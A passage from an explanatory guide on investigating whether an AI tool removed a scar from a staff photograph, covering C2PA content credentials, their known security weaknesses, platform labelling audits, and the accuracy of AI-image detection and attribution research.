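| trainedAlgorithmicMedia | A generative model made the content without using existing media as its main input |
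| compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia | A generative model added to, corrected or enhanced existing content |
| compositeSynthetic | The content mixes several elements, at least one of them generated |
| humanEdits | A person made the change |

The scar's removal by a generative tool should get the second code, but the guide isn't consistent about this. In one example, enhancing an existing picture with an AI tool gets the first code, while in another, removing a tree from a photograph with an AI tool gets the second. An investigator can treat either code as a sign of generative AI, but shouldn't read much into which one was used.

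More files should have such codes from now on. According to Adobe's *Generative AI content transparency*, the company planned to start attaching C2PA records automatically in August 2026 to content that people generate or edit with AI in its main applications. Adobe promises automatic records only for work involving generative AI, so a photograph that someone retouched by hand in the same program might well have no new record.

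An action list without an AI entry clears a program only if the list is complete. The specification recommends that every list include a field indicating whether it is complete. If the field is set to yes, the signer is committed to the claim that no AI edit was made in that session. The lack of an AI entry is much weaker evidence when the field is missing.

#### Where in the picture

An action can mark the region it changed. In the tree example, the record gives a rectangle of 415 by 390 pixels and a description of what used to be there. A small rectangle over the employee's cheek would be very strong evidence that the change happened in that session. It would not show that anyone wanted the change, since the software may have chosen the area itself.

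C2PA lets programs omit the edited region when their edits have no clear boundaries. Instruction-based editors typically regenerate the whole picture, so they have no boundary to report. As a result, the tools most likely to make an unrequested change, such as removing a scar, are the least able to show where they changed the picture.

A record can also mark regions of text. In a PDF, it can show that an AI assistant wrote paragraphs 3 to 5 of the first section. Plain text can also have a manifest, encoded as invisible characters. A record like this in a police report would have answered the question that Draft One left open, at least for whole passages.

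#### What somebody typed

C2PA lets a program store the prompt as an ingredient with the relationship "input to", meaning that the prompt was given to a model to create or modify the file. The program can store reference pictures the same way, along with settings such as the random seed, the number from which a model starts generating.

All of this is optional. The guide warns that prompts may contain personal data and tells software makers to get the author's consent before embedding them. An editor might reasonably refuse, since few freelancers want clients to read their half-finished instructions. A missing prompt is therefore not a sign of guilt.

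### What version 2.4 adds

Version 2.4 of the specification, from April 2026, was still the latest in early December. Its main addition for this purpose is the AI disclosure assertion, which a program attaches to a particular action or ingredient. The program must state the type of model, and can also give the model's name and identifier, the scientific domain of the content and the level of human oversight.

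Recording the model's name is useful because earlier records might name only the editing program, and one company's program can run another company's model. In the Purcell case, this field would have shown which model was used, so no one would have had to rely on Nine's account.

The field for human oversight helps little with the question about decisions. Code that Google (2026) wrote to match version 2.4 lists three values for it: "fully_autonomous", "prompt_guided" and "human_validated". "prompt_guided" would cover both a user who types "brighten this" and one who types "remove the scar". At Nine, somebody may have left the prompt blank and picked one of three thumbnails, which could count as human validation if the software maker interpreted the term broadly. An edit marked "fully_autonomous" would be a better clue, because it would suggest that the program acted without an instruction.

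### The signature names a tool

A famous company's name on a manifest is easy to misread. The signer is normally the maker of the software or device, and the certificate identifies that product. If the freelance editor works in Photoshop, Adobe's name appears on the signature no matter what the editor did with the program.

C2PA chose to concentrate its core standard on "machine" identity starting with version 2.0 in January 2024, as its *Human and Organizational Identity Recommendation* explains. The same version removed the fields that had named human actors.

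The signer doesn't vouch for everything in the manifest. The claim divides assertions into two lists. "Created" assertions come from the signer, which vouches for them. "Gathered" assertions come from elsewhere, such as a person typing into a form, and C2PA doesn't attribute them to the signer. A stored prompt therefore probably belongs on the gathered list. The signature would still reveal any later change to the prompt, but the software maker wouldn't be vouching for its content. Since version 2.3, even the list of actions can be gathered, so an investigator should check how it is classified before treating it as the software maker's own account.

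That account also comes from the software that, under one of the four hypotheses, removed the scar without being asked. If that happened, the main evidence of what the software did is its own record. The record is still useful, because a manifest written automatically at the time of the edit, before anyone had complained, is much better evidence than a denial written afterwards. But the manifest will omit any side effects that the software doesn't register.

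### Naming a person

C2PA recommends a separate standard for people and companies who want their names in the record. It comes from the Creator Assertions Working Group (CAWG), set up in 2024. *C2PA & CAWG* (Perry and Scouten, 2025) contrasts the tool that records the edits with the person or organisation that made the content, under the heading "Two responsible parties, two signatures".

The Creator Assertions Working Group's *Identity Assertion* (2024) describes how the second signature works. The person, or a service acting for them, signs a short list of references to other assertions in the same manifest, including the hash of the file. The software then signs the whole manifest, which contains the identity assertion. The personal signature covers only what is on its own list, so an editor who signed for the hash but not for the list of actions has signed the finished picture without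 confirming how it was made.

The group's example is close to the invented case. Alice, a photojournalist, takes a picture with a camera that records her identity, edits the picture, and sends it to Bob, a photo editor. Bob's program adds a new identity assertion that identifies him as the person responsible for his own edits. The news organisation's system then publishes the picture, and a reader can see all three names.

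According to the specification, a reader should generally take such a signature to mean that the named person authorised the file or took an active part in producing it. It isn't evidence of ownership. It also doesn't prove that the named person was at the keyboard, because it shows only that somebody used the credential, and colleagues share computers. Even if the named person was at the keyboard, the signature covers their whole contribution and doesn't separate what they wanted from what the tool added.

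Signed names vary in how firmly they are tied to a real person. An organisation can sign with its own certificate, which names the organisation but not the employee. Most individuals have no such certificate, but a platform can check their social media accounts, website or identity document and sign a statement on their behalf. That evidence is only as reliable as the platform's checks and the security of the accounts.

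The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Using the CAWG identity assertion*, part of the documentation for a set of free C2PA tools, warns that anyone can set themselves up as a credential issuer. A valid signature from an issuer proves only that it came from whoever controls that issuer's identifier, so the tools reject issuers that aren't on an approved list. Before accepting a name, an investigator should find out who issued the credential and what that issuer checked.

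### Which signers a checker accepts

Anyone can generate a key and sign a file with it, so the fourth step of the check relies on a trust list. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Trust lists* describes it as a list of the authorities that issue certificates to products that follow the C2PA rules. A separate public list names the products.

A product qualifies for a trusted signing certificate through the conformance program, which C2PA opened in 2025. The company signs a legal agreement, fills in a form and goes through an assessment. If C2PA accepts the product, an authority on the trust list can issue signing certificates for it. Each certificate includes an assurance level, which reflects how well the product protects its keys and records. The program started with two levels, and Google's Pixel 10 phone was the first device to reach the higher one, according to the Content Authenticity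 Initiative's *Raising the bar for trust*.

The assessment was lighter at first than the word "conformance" suggests. The Trust over IP Foundation's *The C2PA Conformance Program* (2025) explains that applicants in the first phase declared for themselves that they met the requirements, because audits were complicated and C2PA wanted to launch quickly. In November 2025, Perry and Scouten's slides listed four levels and independent assessment for the second quarter of 2026, with a question mark after the date. In an important case, it is worth finding out whether a product's conformance was self-declared or independently assessed.

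Under C2PA, a manifest is well-formed if it follows the format, valid if it is also untampered and the signer's certificate was good at the time of signing, and trusted if the certificate also traces back to an accepted authority. Users can add authorities to the checking program, so the same manifest may be trusted on one computer and only valid on another.

A product's absence from the list reveals little about its user. The World Privacy Forum, a privacy research group, objected that C2PA claims not to judge whether content is trustworthy, yet a lack of C2PA data can count against it. A freelancer with an old copy of an editing program would leave a gap in the file's history where the client and the platform had complete records, but that gap is no reason to suspect the freelancer.

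### Finding a manifest that has come off the file

Many programs and platforms discard a picture's manifest when they save a new version of the picture. C2PA therefore keeps a second copy in an online manifest repository, and the picture itself can be used to find it. The specification calls this connection a soft binding, and there are two kinds.

An invisible watermark is a signal hidden in the picture that a matching decoder can read. It can hold an identifier, which the repository uses to find and return the manifest. The program has to add the watermark before the manifest goes missing.

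A fingerprint, or perceptual hash, is a code calculated from what the picture looks like, and nothing is added to the picture itself. A smaller or recompressed version has a similar code, whereas an ordinary hash changes completely if a single byte of the file changes. The repository compares the code with those it has stored and returns the closest match.

C2PA forbids programs from using a soft binding as a hard one, and the scar shows why. The scar takes up so little of the portrait that the pictures with and without it would probably have almost the same fingerprint. A search for the published picture could therefore return the manifest of the original photograph, which has a clean history with no AI in it. Watermarks have a similar problem, because a watermark can survive an edit that changes the face. In both cases, the recovered manifest describes an earlier version of the picture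 and doesn't record later edits.

A recovered manifest can still be valuable. Suppose the platform discarded the manifest, but a watermark leads to the one that the client's cropping program wrote. If that manifest includes a thumbnail showing the scar, the client uploaded a picture with the scar, and the platform is the main remaining candidate.

### The staff photograph with every record in place

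Assume that a camera, an editing program, a cropping program and the platform all followed the standard, and that nothing went missing on the way. The published picture would then have four manifests. In plain words, if the change happened in the editor's session, they might look like this:

1. Signed by the camera maker: "This camera created the picture by photographing a scene."
2. Signed by the maker of the editing program: "This program opened the camera's picture. It adjusted the brightness, then edited the picture with a generative model, which has this name. The list is complete."
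3. Signed by the maker of the cropping program: "This program opened the picture from the editing program and cropped it. The list is complete."
4. Signed by the platform: "This system opened the cropped picture, resized it and saved it in another format. The list is complete."

Each manifest would also include the hash of the picture at that point, a link to the previous manifest, and preferably a time-stamp and a thumbnail. The editor's name would appear in the second manifest only if the editor had chosen to add it.

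The four hypotheses would leave different traces:

| What happened | What the chain would show | What the client could conclude |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The editor asked for the removal | An AI edit in the second manifest, and perhaps a prompt that asks for it | The change came from the editor's session; deliberate only if the prompt or instruction is there |
| The editor's software removed the scar unrequested | The same AI edit in the second manifest, and perhaps a prompt that asks for something else | The change came from the editor's session; unrequested only if the prompt or instruction is there |
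| The client removed it | An AI edit in the third manifest, after a second one whose thumbnail still has the scar | The change came from the client's session, but not which employee made it |
| The platform removed it | An "enhanced" entry in the fourth manifest, perhaps without an AI code | The change came from the platform's own processing |

Without the prompt, the first two rows are identical, with the same program, model, time and AI code. The chain would narrow the four candidates only to these two, for which the editor's blame differs most. If the prompt is "remove the scar on her left cheek", that settles the question. If it is "brighten the face", the change was almost certainly unrequested, provided the manifest includes every prompt from the session. A vague prompt such as "make her look professional" would leave the question open even with a complete record.

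Some tools don't use prompts. If the editor clicked on the scar with a brush that repairs blemishes, the best evidence would be a recorded action with a small region and a description of the tool. A one-click "improve portrait" button could produce almost the same entry without the editor noticing the scar. The software's maker should be able to explain which feature writes which entry, and the investigator can test the features on another portrait and read the resulting manifests.

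The third row also depends on thumbnails. Suppose the editor used AI to replace the background, and a member of the client's staff used AI to tidy the edges after cropping. Both manifests would contain an AI edit, and nobody could tell from the codes or model names which edit removed the scar. The edited regions would help, if the programs recorded them. Otherwise somebody has to compare the pictures, and a thumbnail may be too small to show a scar, so the investigator still needs the copies collected at the start. The hashes in the chain confirm that they are the right copies.

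The platform that signed the entry may also have made the alteration, so the client would be relying on the platform's description of its own processing. A platform might choose how to label its method, as YouTube did when it called its processing traditional machine learning rather than generative AI. The "enhanced" entry would then have no AI code, and someone searching the chain only for AI would miss the step that removed the scar.

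The manifests may also contain no AI edit. If the lists are complete and accurate, the most likely explanations are that someone painted out the scar by hand, which should appear as an edit with the code for human work, or that resizing blurred it. The employee's complaint would be just as serious, but the alteration would not be AI-generated.

An identity assertion from the editor would strengthen the first two rows but wouldn't help distinguish between them. It would tie the editor to the session, and if it covered the hash, it would show that the editor had put their name to a picture in which the scar was already gone. The editor could still say, quite possibly truthfully, that they hadn't looked closely at the cheek.

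## When the signed history is missing or wrong

The example with four manifests assumed that every program wrote a record and none discarded one. In a real dispute, the client is more likely to open the published picture in a checking program and find no record. The client might also find a record that passes the check but describes the picture wrongly, or one that conflicts with a watermark in the same picture.

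### When there is no record

Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, has audited how often social media platforms label AI content. In the first audit, from October 2025, it published 516 posts with AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms labelled 169 of them, or 33 per cent. Pinterest had the highest rate, at 55 per cent. Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generators, and TikTok labelled only videos made with its in-app tool.

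For the second audit, in March 2026, Indicator made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI and posted them on the same five platforms. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67 per cent, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images and was the only platform that hadn't improved since October. AI Frontiers' *AI content must now carry a label* reports that EU and California rules on marking AI content took effect on 2 August 2026, so rates may have risen since the audit.

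A label appears only if the generator writes a record and the platform reads it. IPTC, the standards body that maintains the source codes, used the March results to work out whether the generator or the platform had failed. OpenAI and Google put the code for AI-generated content inside a C2PA manifest. Meta AI writes the same code into the picture's ordinary, unsigned metadata. Indicator found that Meta AI didn't seem to add a C2PA record, although Meta sits on C2PA's steering committee. Instagram seems to look only for the code in the ordinary metadata, and LinkedIn only for C2PA manifests. Pinterest looks for both, but it could read only OpenAI's manifests, not Google's more complex ones.

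LinkedIn and Pinterest probably got the same score because each covered two of the three generators. LinkedIn recognised everything from Google and OpenAI but nothing from Meta, while Pinterest missed Google's content. A missing label on LinkedIn could therefore just mean that someone had used Meta AI.

Andy Parsons, who is responsible for content authenticity at Adobe, told Indicator that many platforms read C2PA data and sometimes use it only internally, without showing it to users. An investigator who sees no label should get the file itself and open it in a program that checks for C2PA data. If the downloaded copy has no manifest, the platform may still have the original upload.

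The file may also have lost its record before it reached the platform. C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) warns that a screenshot, or an export through a tool that removes metadata, can strip the record. C2PA's security notes state that the standard does not protect against someone removing the record completely. Many programs never write one. By mid-May 2026, only 54 products from 31 companies had passed C2PA's conformance program, although other products can write records too.

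#### Why a missing record is evidence against nobody

A missing record counts against the editor only if the editor is more likely to lose it after removing the scar than after leaving the scar alone. Usually the two are equally likely. An old editing program drops the manifest whatever its user does to the face, and a platform that strips metadata strips it from every upload. The gap therefore doesn't support an accusation by the client or the platform against the editor, or prove the editor's claim that nobody used AI.

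C2PA's guidance recommends treating content with missing or invalid credentials "cautiously". That is reasonable advice for a newsroom deciding whether to print a stranger's photograph, but it isn't a reason to suspect whoever handled the file last. The recipient's software can make a missing record stand out. Sood (2026), in *Google Messages just made it easier to spot AI-edited photos*, reported that Google Messages now displays credentials on Android phones but shows no such information for media without them.

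A missing manifest should prompt a question in one situation, when the client's original had a manifest, the editor's returned file has none, and the editor names a program that normally preserves them. The investigator can run another signed photograph through that program with the same export settings. If its manifest survives, the editor's file probably went through something else as well. The editor may have sent it through a chat app or used a second program for the background, so this result is a reason to ask for the working file, not proof of a cover-up.

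### When a valid record misleads

A checking program tests whether a record is intact and who signed it, but some of those tests are weaker than they look. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) is the first comprehensive independent security analysis of C2PA. It covers version 2.2 of the specification, several checking programs and an early version of the conformance program. The researchers also modelled the protocol mathematically and searched the model for ways to cheat the protocol.

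C2PA makes two security promises. A checker should detect any change to the signed claim, and any change to the parts of the file that the hash covers. The team added three goals that it considered essential. The signing program and the checker should agree on the time of signing, different checkers should agree with each other, and the hash should cover the whole file. The team concluded that C2PA achieves none of the five. C2PA never promised the three added goals, but anyone using a manifest to settle a dispute needs them.

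#### Dates and the parts of the file outside the hash

A C2PA signature protects the picture, and the time-stamp protects the signature, but nothing in the signed data refers to the time-stamp. Golaszewski and colleagues found that someone could therefore replace the time-stamp, and checkers would display the new date without a warning.

The possibility of replacing time-stamps weakens their use in exposing an editor who exports a new "returned file" a month late. They are still useful because an honest time-stamp authority certifies only the current time, so replacing a time-stamp should only make a signature look newer than it is.

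Backdating is still possible another way, because C2PA lets a program exclude parts of a file from the hash. Buchanan (2026), in *How to Hack Time, With C2PA*, used this to publish a picture of winning lottery numbers with a record that validated and a time-stamp from hours before the draw.

One reason to exclude data from the hash is privacy, since a photographer may want to delete a photograph's location later without invalidating the record. Google's Pixel 10 Pro phone excludes the location. Golaszewski and colleagues changed the location in a photograph from this phone, and a conforming checker accepted the file and displayed the false location.

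An ordinary manifest excludes only metadata and the manifest itself from the hash, so painting out a scar would still cause a hash mismatch. If a lot depends on the record, a specialist should list the excluded parts and confirm that the picture data isn't among them. The date should also match something outside the file, such as the email that carried it.

#### The Nikon Z6 III and revoked certificates

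When someone misuses a signing key, its owner can have the issuing authority revoke the certificate before it expires. Adam Horshack showed how to make Nikon's Z6 III camera sign an AI image as if it were a photograph, and Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. Golaszewski and colleagues reported in April 2026 that Adobe's checker still accepted the signature as valid, while another conforming checker, Verifieddit, rejected it. Neither checker showed that the certificate had been revoked.

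C2PA makes the revocation check optional to protect privacy. Asking an authority about a certificate reveals something about what the checker's user is looking at. Golaszewski and colleagues replied that checkers could download lists of revoked certificates, which would reveal much less, but C2PA forbids this. C2PA also designed manifests to remain valid after their certificates expire or are revoked. Otherwise, a photographer could lose the record for years of genuine pictures because of one problem with a camera model. But the manifest of a picture forged before the revocation can also remain valid.

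An investigator who finds a camera's signature should therefore ask the manufacturer whether it has withdrawn any certificates for that model, and when, because a "valid" result doesn't show this.

Even a more secure device can sign a false image. Buchanan (2026), in *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality*, published an AI image that validated as an unedited photograph from Google's Pixel Camera app, which held the highest assurance level that C2PA defined at the time. The phone kept its signing key in secure hardware, but Buchanan got the image signed without extracting the key.

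#### Genuine records that fail

An unaltered file can also fail the check. A picture from the Arizona Secretary of State's C2PA pilot validated in January 2025. A year later, Golaszewski and colleagues found that the unchanged file failed in two widely used checkers. Such records stop working partly because certificates expire. US law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months, so this record would have failed well before that period ended.

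The result of a check can also depend on whether the checker still applies the rules for C2PA's older, interim trust list. C2PA froze that list on 1 January 2026 and now encourages companies to use the official one. Quinn (2025), managing director of IPTC, said in a presentation that under the older rules, content signed while a certificate on the interim list was valid would always count as valid.

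Golaszewski and colleagues found that checkers also disagreed about other aspects of the same image, including whether it was AI-generated. They blamed overly loose rules, missing information such as version numbers, and the lack of source-code checks in the conformance program. An investigator should run at least two checkers on the day the file arrives and save the full output with the program, version and trust list. If the checkers disagree, the final account should include both results, because someone else can easily run the checker that the investigator left out.

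#### What C2PA has fixed

C2PA's news list through July 2026 contains no reply to the analysis. Golaszewski and colleagues wrote that version 2.3 of the specification and the Pixel 10 Pro incorporated some of their suggestions, but that version 2.4 addressed none of their concerns.

C2PA (2026) advertised "stronger security" when it announced version 2.3. According to the version history, a manifest can now state which version of the specification its program followed and which trust list the program used to validate earlier manifests. Version 2.3 also clarified how checkers should handle answers about revocation. These changes should make it easier to find out why two checkers disagree. However, the same version extended the use of exclusions to more ways of hashing a file.

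For now, a place on C2PA's list of conforming products isn't proof that the software records its edits accurately. Companies could at first declare their own conformance, and Golaszewski and colleagues found that nobody examined the products' functions or source code. They studied version 0.1 of the program, so later assessments may be stricter. C2PA's guidance from July 2026 still describes conformance as an independent sign that a product implements the standard correctly.

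The team advised against relying on C2PA for journalism or legal evidence. That is good advice if the manifest is the only evidence. In a dispute about a staff photograph, there are usually other records, and forging a manifest takes skill and a motive. Software that accidentally leaves edits out of the manifest is probably a more common problem than forgery. A manifest that matches the emailed copies and the working file is still strong evidence, because a forger would have had to make all of them agree.

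### When the record and a watermark disagree

A manifest and a watermark can each pass their own check and still contradict each other. Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026) made such files for *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*. They generated 500 pictures with Stable Diffusion XL, an openly available image model, and added an invisible watermark that identified them as AI-generated. They signed some copies with an honest manifest that gave the code for an AI source and named the model, and others with a manifest that recorded only an edit in a photo program. Both kinds of manifest passed the signature check, and the watermark remained readable.

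C2PA's guidance requires a source type for a newly created file, so Nemecek and colleagues were only partly right to argue that the specification allows a signer to leave out the AI origin. The requirement did not apply to the misleading manifest because it described an edit instead of a creation.

They then tested a program that reads both signals and compares them. It sorted all 3,500 test pictures correctly, including copies that the team had compressed, cropped or put through a simulated screenshot. But every picture was AI-generated, including those with a clean manifest and no watermark, which the paper calls "authenticated content". The perfect score therefore shows only that the program correctly identified each file's signals. It couldn't have detected that the pictures in that group were synthetic. The team had also signed the manifests with its own certificates, so an ordinary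 checker would report them as valid but not trusted.

The comparison is still useful, but a contradiction doesn't prove dishonesty. Suppose the freelance editor replaced the background of the staff photograph with a tool that adds a watermark, then saved the picture in a program that discarded the manifest. The client's cropping program would receive a file with no history and start a new history, which would accurately list the crop and no AI edit. The watermark would also be accurate in showing that AI was involved at some point.

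In that case, the missing step happened before the oldest surviving manifest. The investigator can check the earlier copies to find the first one with the watermark. If that is the file the editor returned, the AI tool ran during the editor's work. This doesn't show that the tool removed the scar, because a watermark usually doesn't identify the edit that added it.

The watermark reading could also be wrong. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, reported in October that Google's AI detector had classified five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, although the people who posted them denied it. Google updated the tool after the investigation. The denials don't prove that the images were genuine, but the update is a good reason to repeat any earlier reading.

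#### Attacks that reverse the signals

Someone can also create a contradiction deliberately. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), describes "reversal" attacks, which make genuine content look synthetic or synthetic content look genuine. For example, someone could try to discredit a real photograph by making a trivial AI edit to it, so that a platform labels the whole picture AI-modified.

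The same confusion can arise without an attacker. If the editor used AI only on the background, a label that covers the whole picture makes the editor look responsible for the missing scar too. Young and colleagues recommend that checking sites show where in a picture an edit happened and, when possible, what the picture looked like before. Those details would protect the editor if the editing program recorded them.

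#### Linking the manifest to the watermark

Young and colleagues recommend that generators routinely add a watermark that links to the stored manifest, which C2PA's soft bindings already allow. In the files Nemecek and colleagues made, the watermark would have led to a manifest recording the AI origin, and the misleading manifest would have stood out.

Microsoft helped found C2PA, so it has an interest in this solution, but the report acknowledges the solution's limits. A conventional camera without an internet connection can't provide what the report calls "high-confidence" results, and the report asks manufacturers to build secure hardware into such devices. Buchanan's phone had secure hardware and still signed a false picture, so hardware that protects only the key isn't enough. The report also concludes that fingerprints can't support high-confidence results, though they are valuable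 when an expert examines a file by hand.

Young and colleagues suggest that public checking sites show only high-confidence results, but that companies also give forensic investigators access to weaker signals. An investigator who gets nothing from a public site should therefore ask the company whether it has signals the site doesn't show.

### What to infer from each result

| Result | What it supports | What it doesn't show | What to do next |
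| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The platform shows no label | Almost nothing, because the platform may ignore or hide the record | That the file has no record | Check the file itself and ask for the original upload |
| The file has no record | That some program never wrote one, or that something removed it | Who made the change, or that anyone hid it | Check earlier copies and search for a stored manifest |
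| The record is valid and trusted, and lists an AI edit | An AI edit in that session | That this edit removed the scar, or that anyone asked for it | Compare the pictures from before and after the session |
| The record is valid and trusted, and lists no AI edit | No AI edit in that session, if the list is marked as complete | That no AI tool ran before the oldest surviving manifest | Look for a watermark and compare earlier copies |
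| The record is valid, but the signer isn't on the trust list | That nobody has changed the signed parts since the signing | Who signed it, since anyone can make a certificate | Find out who controls the certificate |
| The record is invalid because the hash doesn't match | That the file changed after the last signature, or that the record belongs to another file | What changed, or who changed it | Get the copy that matches the last signature |
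| The record is invalid because of its certificate | That the certificate has expired, or that its issuer has revoked it | That anyone altered the picture | Find out which applies, and the date |
| Two checkers disagree | That they use different rules, versions or trust lists | That either is right | Save both outputs and ask a specialist to explain the difference |
| The record lists no AI edit, but a watermark indicates AI | That a step is missing from the history, or that one signal is wrong | That the signer lied | Find the earliest copy with the watermark, and repeat the reading |

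## What tests of the file can show

When a file has no reliable signed history, the client can still examine the picture itself. AI models leave statistical traces in the pixels they generate, and software can search for them. The client wants such software to show whether an AI tool removed the scar from the published staff photograph, which tool it was, and who used it. Existing tests can answer parts of this, some well and some barely better than guessing.

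Tests are usually much more accurate when the investigator has an earlier copy of the file. A blind test examines only the suspicious file, while other tests compare it with the original. The client in the invented case kept the photograph it sent to the editor, so it can use both types.

### Did an AI model change the picture?

A detector's recall is the share of altered items it catches, and its false-positive rate is the share of genuine items it wrongly flags. Neither means much alone, because a detector that flags everything has perfect recall. Balanced accuracy combines them by averaging recall and the share of genuine items the detector correctly passes, so tossing a coin scores 50 per cent on average.

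Detectors often do well on pictures that researchers generated to test them. *WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested them on pictures that had circulated in public. The team followed news sites, fact-checkers and social media posts to collect 600 AI-generated or AI-edited images, each with evidence of AI use, such as the creator's admission or the unaltered original. It added 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects and ran 24 detectors on the full set.

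| Type of detector | AI images caught | Genuine photographs wrongly flagged | Balanced accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ten programs that look for visual traces | 27.6% | 11.6% | 58.0% |
| Six multimodal models adapted for forensic work | 38.7% | 17.8% | 60.4% |
| Eight general multimodal models, the kind behind chatbots | 51.9% | 5.6% | 73.1% |

Individual detectors differed widely. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash did best, catching 60 per cent of the AI images and flagging under 2 per cent of the photographs. A flag from it is therefore fairly good evidence of AI use, but a "genuine" verdict on an image is weak evidence because it missed 40 per cent of the AI images. FakeVLM, one of the specialised models, flagged half of the genuine photographs. A detector the team built averaged 95 per cent on eight older test collections but 61 per cent on this one.

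Part of the general models' lead came from clues outside the pixels. Some posts included a visible generator logo or a caption about an event the model had information on. When the team cropped 126 posts down to the picture, the general models' recall fell by 12.8 percentage points on average, while the visual detectors' recall rose by 5. A staff photograph provides no such clues, since a chatbot has no information about whether an ordinary employee has a scar. The 73 per cent figure is therefore probably too high for the invented case, although the team ran these models with reasoning off or set low, and they might do better with more reasoning.

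The most relevant part of the study tested detectors on 20 edited pictures and their originals. To get a pair right, a detector had to flag the edit and pass the original, seeing each picture separately. On 17 of the 20 pairs, most detectors classified both pictures as real. Gemini 3.8 Flash got eight pairs right and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol got one. In one pair, AI had removed two parked vehicles from a photograph of a shopfront, which somebody then submitted as proof that a fire hazard was gone. None of the 24 detectors got that pair right. In another case from the collection, AI had added facial detail to low-resolution footage, much as the tool at Se og Hør did with a grainy photograph, and 23 detectors classified the result as real.

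Twenty pairs is a small sample. But a scar is much smaller than a parked car, so a blind detector's result that the staff photograph is genuine would be almost useless to the client.

### Where in the picture is the change?

Finding where a picture was changed should help more than learning only whether it was, because an AI edit to the background doesn't show that the employee's cheek was altered. For *LocateEdit-Bench* (2026), Wu, Li and colleagues made 231,000 edited pictures with four AI editors that follow typed instructions to add an object, replace one, or change one of its properties. They then trained eight programs to outline the edited area.

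The best program's outlines overlapped with the correct ones by 77 per cent on average, measured as the area both covered divided by the area either covered. JPEG compression, the usual way to shrink photo files, reduced that to 72 per cent. Most programs did worse when the team trained them on one editor's pictures and tested them on another's.

The benchmark is less useful for investigating unrequested changes because its correct answers mark only the object named in the instruction. Software identified and outlined that object, and the team didn't measure which pixels had changed. The team also filtered out pictures in which the background had changed too much. If a user asked for a new lamp and the tool also smoothed a face, the benchmark would treat the lamp as the whole edit or leave the picture out. Programs trained on this data learn to find requested changes.

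#### Detectors that find the tool and miss the edit

*Seeing the Edit* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) casts doubt on what such programs respond to. It tested detectors on pictures edited by Nano-Banana, Google's instruction-based editor, and scored each detector by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen edited picture gets a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine one. Guessing gives 50 per cent. None of the existing detectors it tested exceeded 58 per cent, but three forensic programs trained on Nano-Banana's edits reached between 98.7 and 100 per cent.

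The team then made several versions of each of 630 edits. In one, it restored every visibly changed part from the original, which left a picture that had gone through the editor but contained no edit. In another, it pasted only the edited part into the untouched original. A control had a pasted patch with no edit in it. The table shows how well two of the trained programs distinguished each version from the original photograph.

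| Version | TruFor | MVSS-Net |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The complete edit | 96.4 | 100.0 |
| The editor's output with the edit undone | 82.4 | 98.5 |
| The original with only the edited part pasted in | 71.9 | 92.1 |
| The original with an unedited patch pasted in | 49.0 | 50.7 |

Both programs detected the editor's output more easily after the edit had been undone than they detected the original photograph with the edited part pasted in, although only the second image contains an edit. They were mainly detecting a trace that Nano-Banana leaves across the entire image. The trace could be SynthID, the invisible watermark Google adds to its output, or a side effect of regenerating the picture, and the study didn't determine which. When the same photographs were edited with Qwen-Image-Edit instead, the three trained programs scored between 41 and 70.

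Suppose the freelance editor used Nano-Banana to replace the background of the staff photograph, and somebody at the client later painted out the scar by hand. A trained detector would flag the published picture, but the flag would show only that the picture had gone through the tool at some point, not that AI removed the scar. If the investigator runs the detector on every copy, the first copy with the trace shows when the tool ran, just as with a watermark.

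Some detectors also give reasons for their verdicts, and these need even more care. Nguyen and colleagues trained a model to cite suspicious regions before giving a verdict, then painted over the region it had cited and asked again. The verdict changed for 77 per cent of the edited images, but also for 68 per cent of the genuine photographs that the model had wrongly flagged. Painting over a random region of the same shape changed about 37 per cent of verdicts in both groups. The model's verdict therefore depends on the region it cites, whether or not anyone edited that region, so a detector's description of unnaturally smooth skin on the left cheek is not evidence that somebody altered the cheek.

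#### Comparing with the original

Nguyen and colleagues made reference outlines of the edits in their data by lining up each edited image with its original and calculating the difference. A client with both copies can do the same, which is much better than relying on a program's guess from one picture. Small changes are still difficult to outline this way. Reviewers who checked a sample rated 89 per cent of the outlines for regional edits as usable, but only 69 per cent of those for local ones. For a scar, comparing the copies by eye is still the best test.

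### Which model made the change?

A camera's sensor has tiny flaws that leave a faint, consistent pattern in every photograph, which forensic examiners use to link pictures to cameras. Image generators similarly leave statistical traces in their output, called a model fingerprint, that suggest which AI model produced it.

*Scalable Black-Box Model Attribution for Images* (Livne, Jevnisek and Avidan, 2026) describes a small neural network trained to recognise these fingerprints. The network divides a picture into squares of 64 by 64 pixels, estimates the source of each square, and combines the estimates. It identified the right generator for 98.9 per cent of pictures when there were 25 candidates, and for 95.0 per cent in a more varied collection with 27 candidates.

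The fingerprint is in the image's finest detail. When the researchers filtered that detail out, accuracy collapsed, whereas removing the broad shapes and colours reduced it far less. They also transferred the fine detail from an AI-generated image to a real photograph, and as they increased its strength, the network increasingly attributed the photograph to the AI model. A skilled person could presumably do this to mislead an investigator, but the researchers didn't test their network against deliberate attempts to fool it.

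These figures are for pictures that a model generated from scratch, not for edited photographs. The network can also name only the models on its list of candidates. It can flag a picture as coming from an unknown source when its confidence is low, but it does this least reliably for modified versions of a listed model, which it tends to attribute to the listed model itself. A model's name from such a test is therefore best read as "this model or a closely related one".

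#### Re-editing the original

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *EditTrack*, developed a test specifically for edits. It needs the original, the suspicious picture and a list of candidate editing tools, which it treats as black boxes. It works like this:

1. A captioning program describes both pictures, and the two descriptions together become an editing prompt.
2. Each candidate tool edits the original using that prompt.
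3. Each candidate also edits the suspicious picture using the same prompt.
4. Software compares every result with the suspicious picture on six measures, which cover layout, content and colour. This gives twelve numbers per tool.
5. A small trained classifier takes all the numbers together and picks one of the tools, or "not edited from this original".

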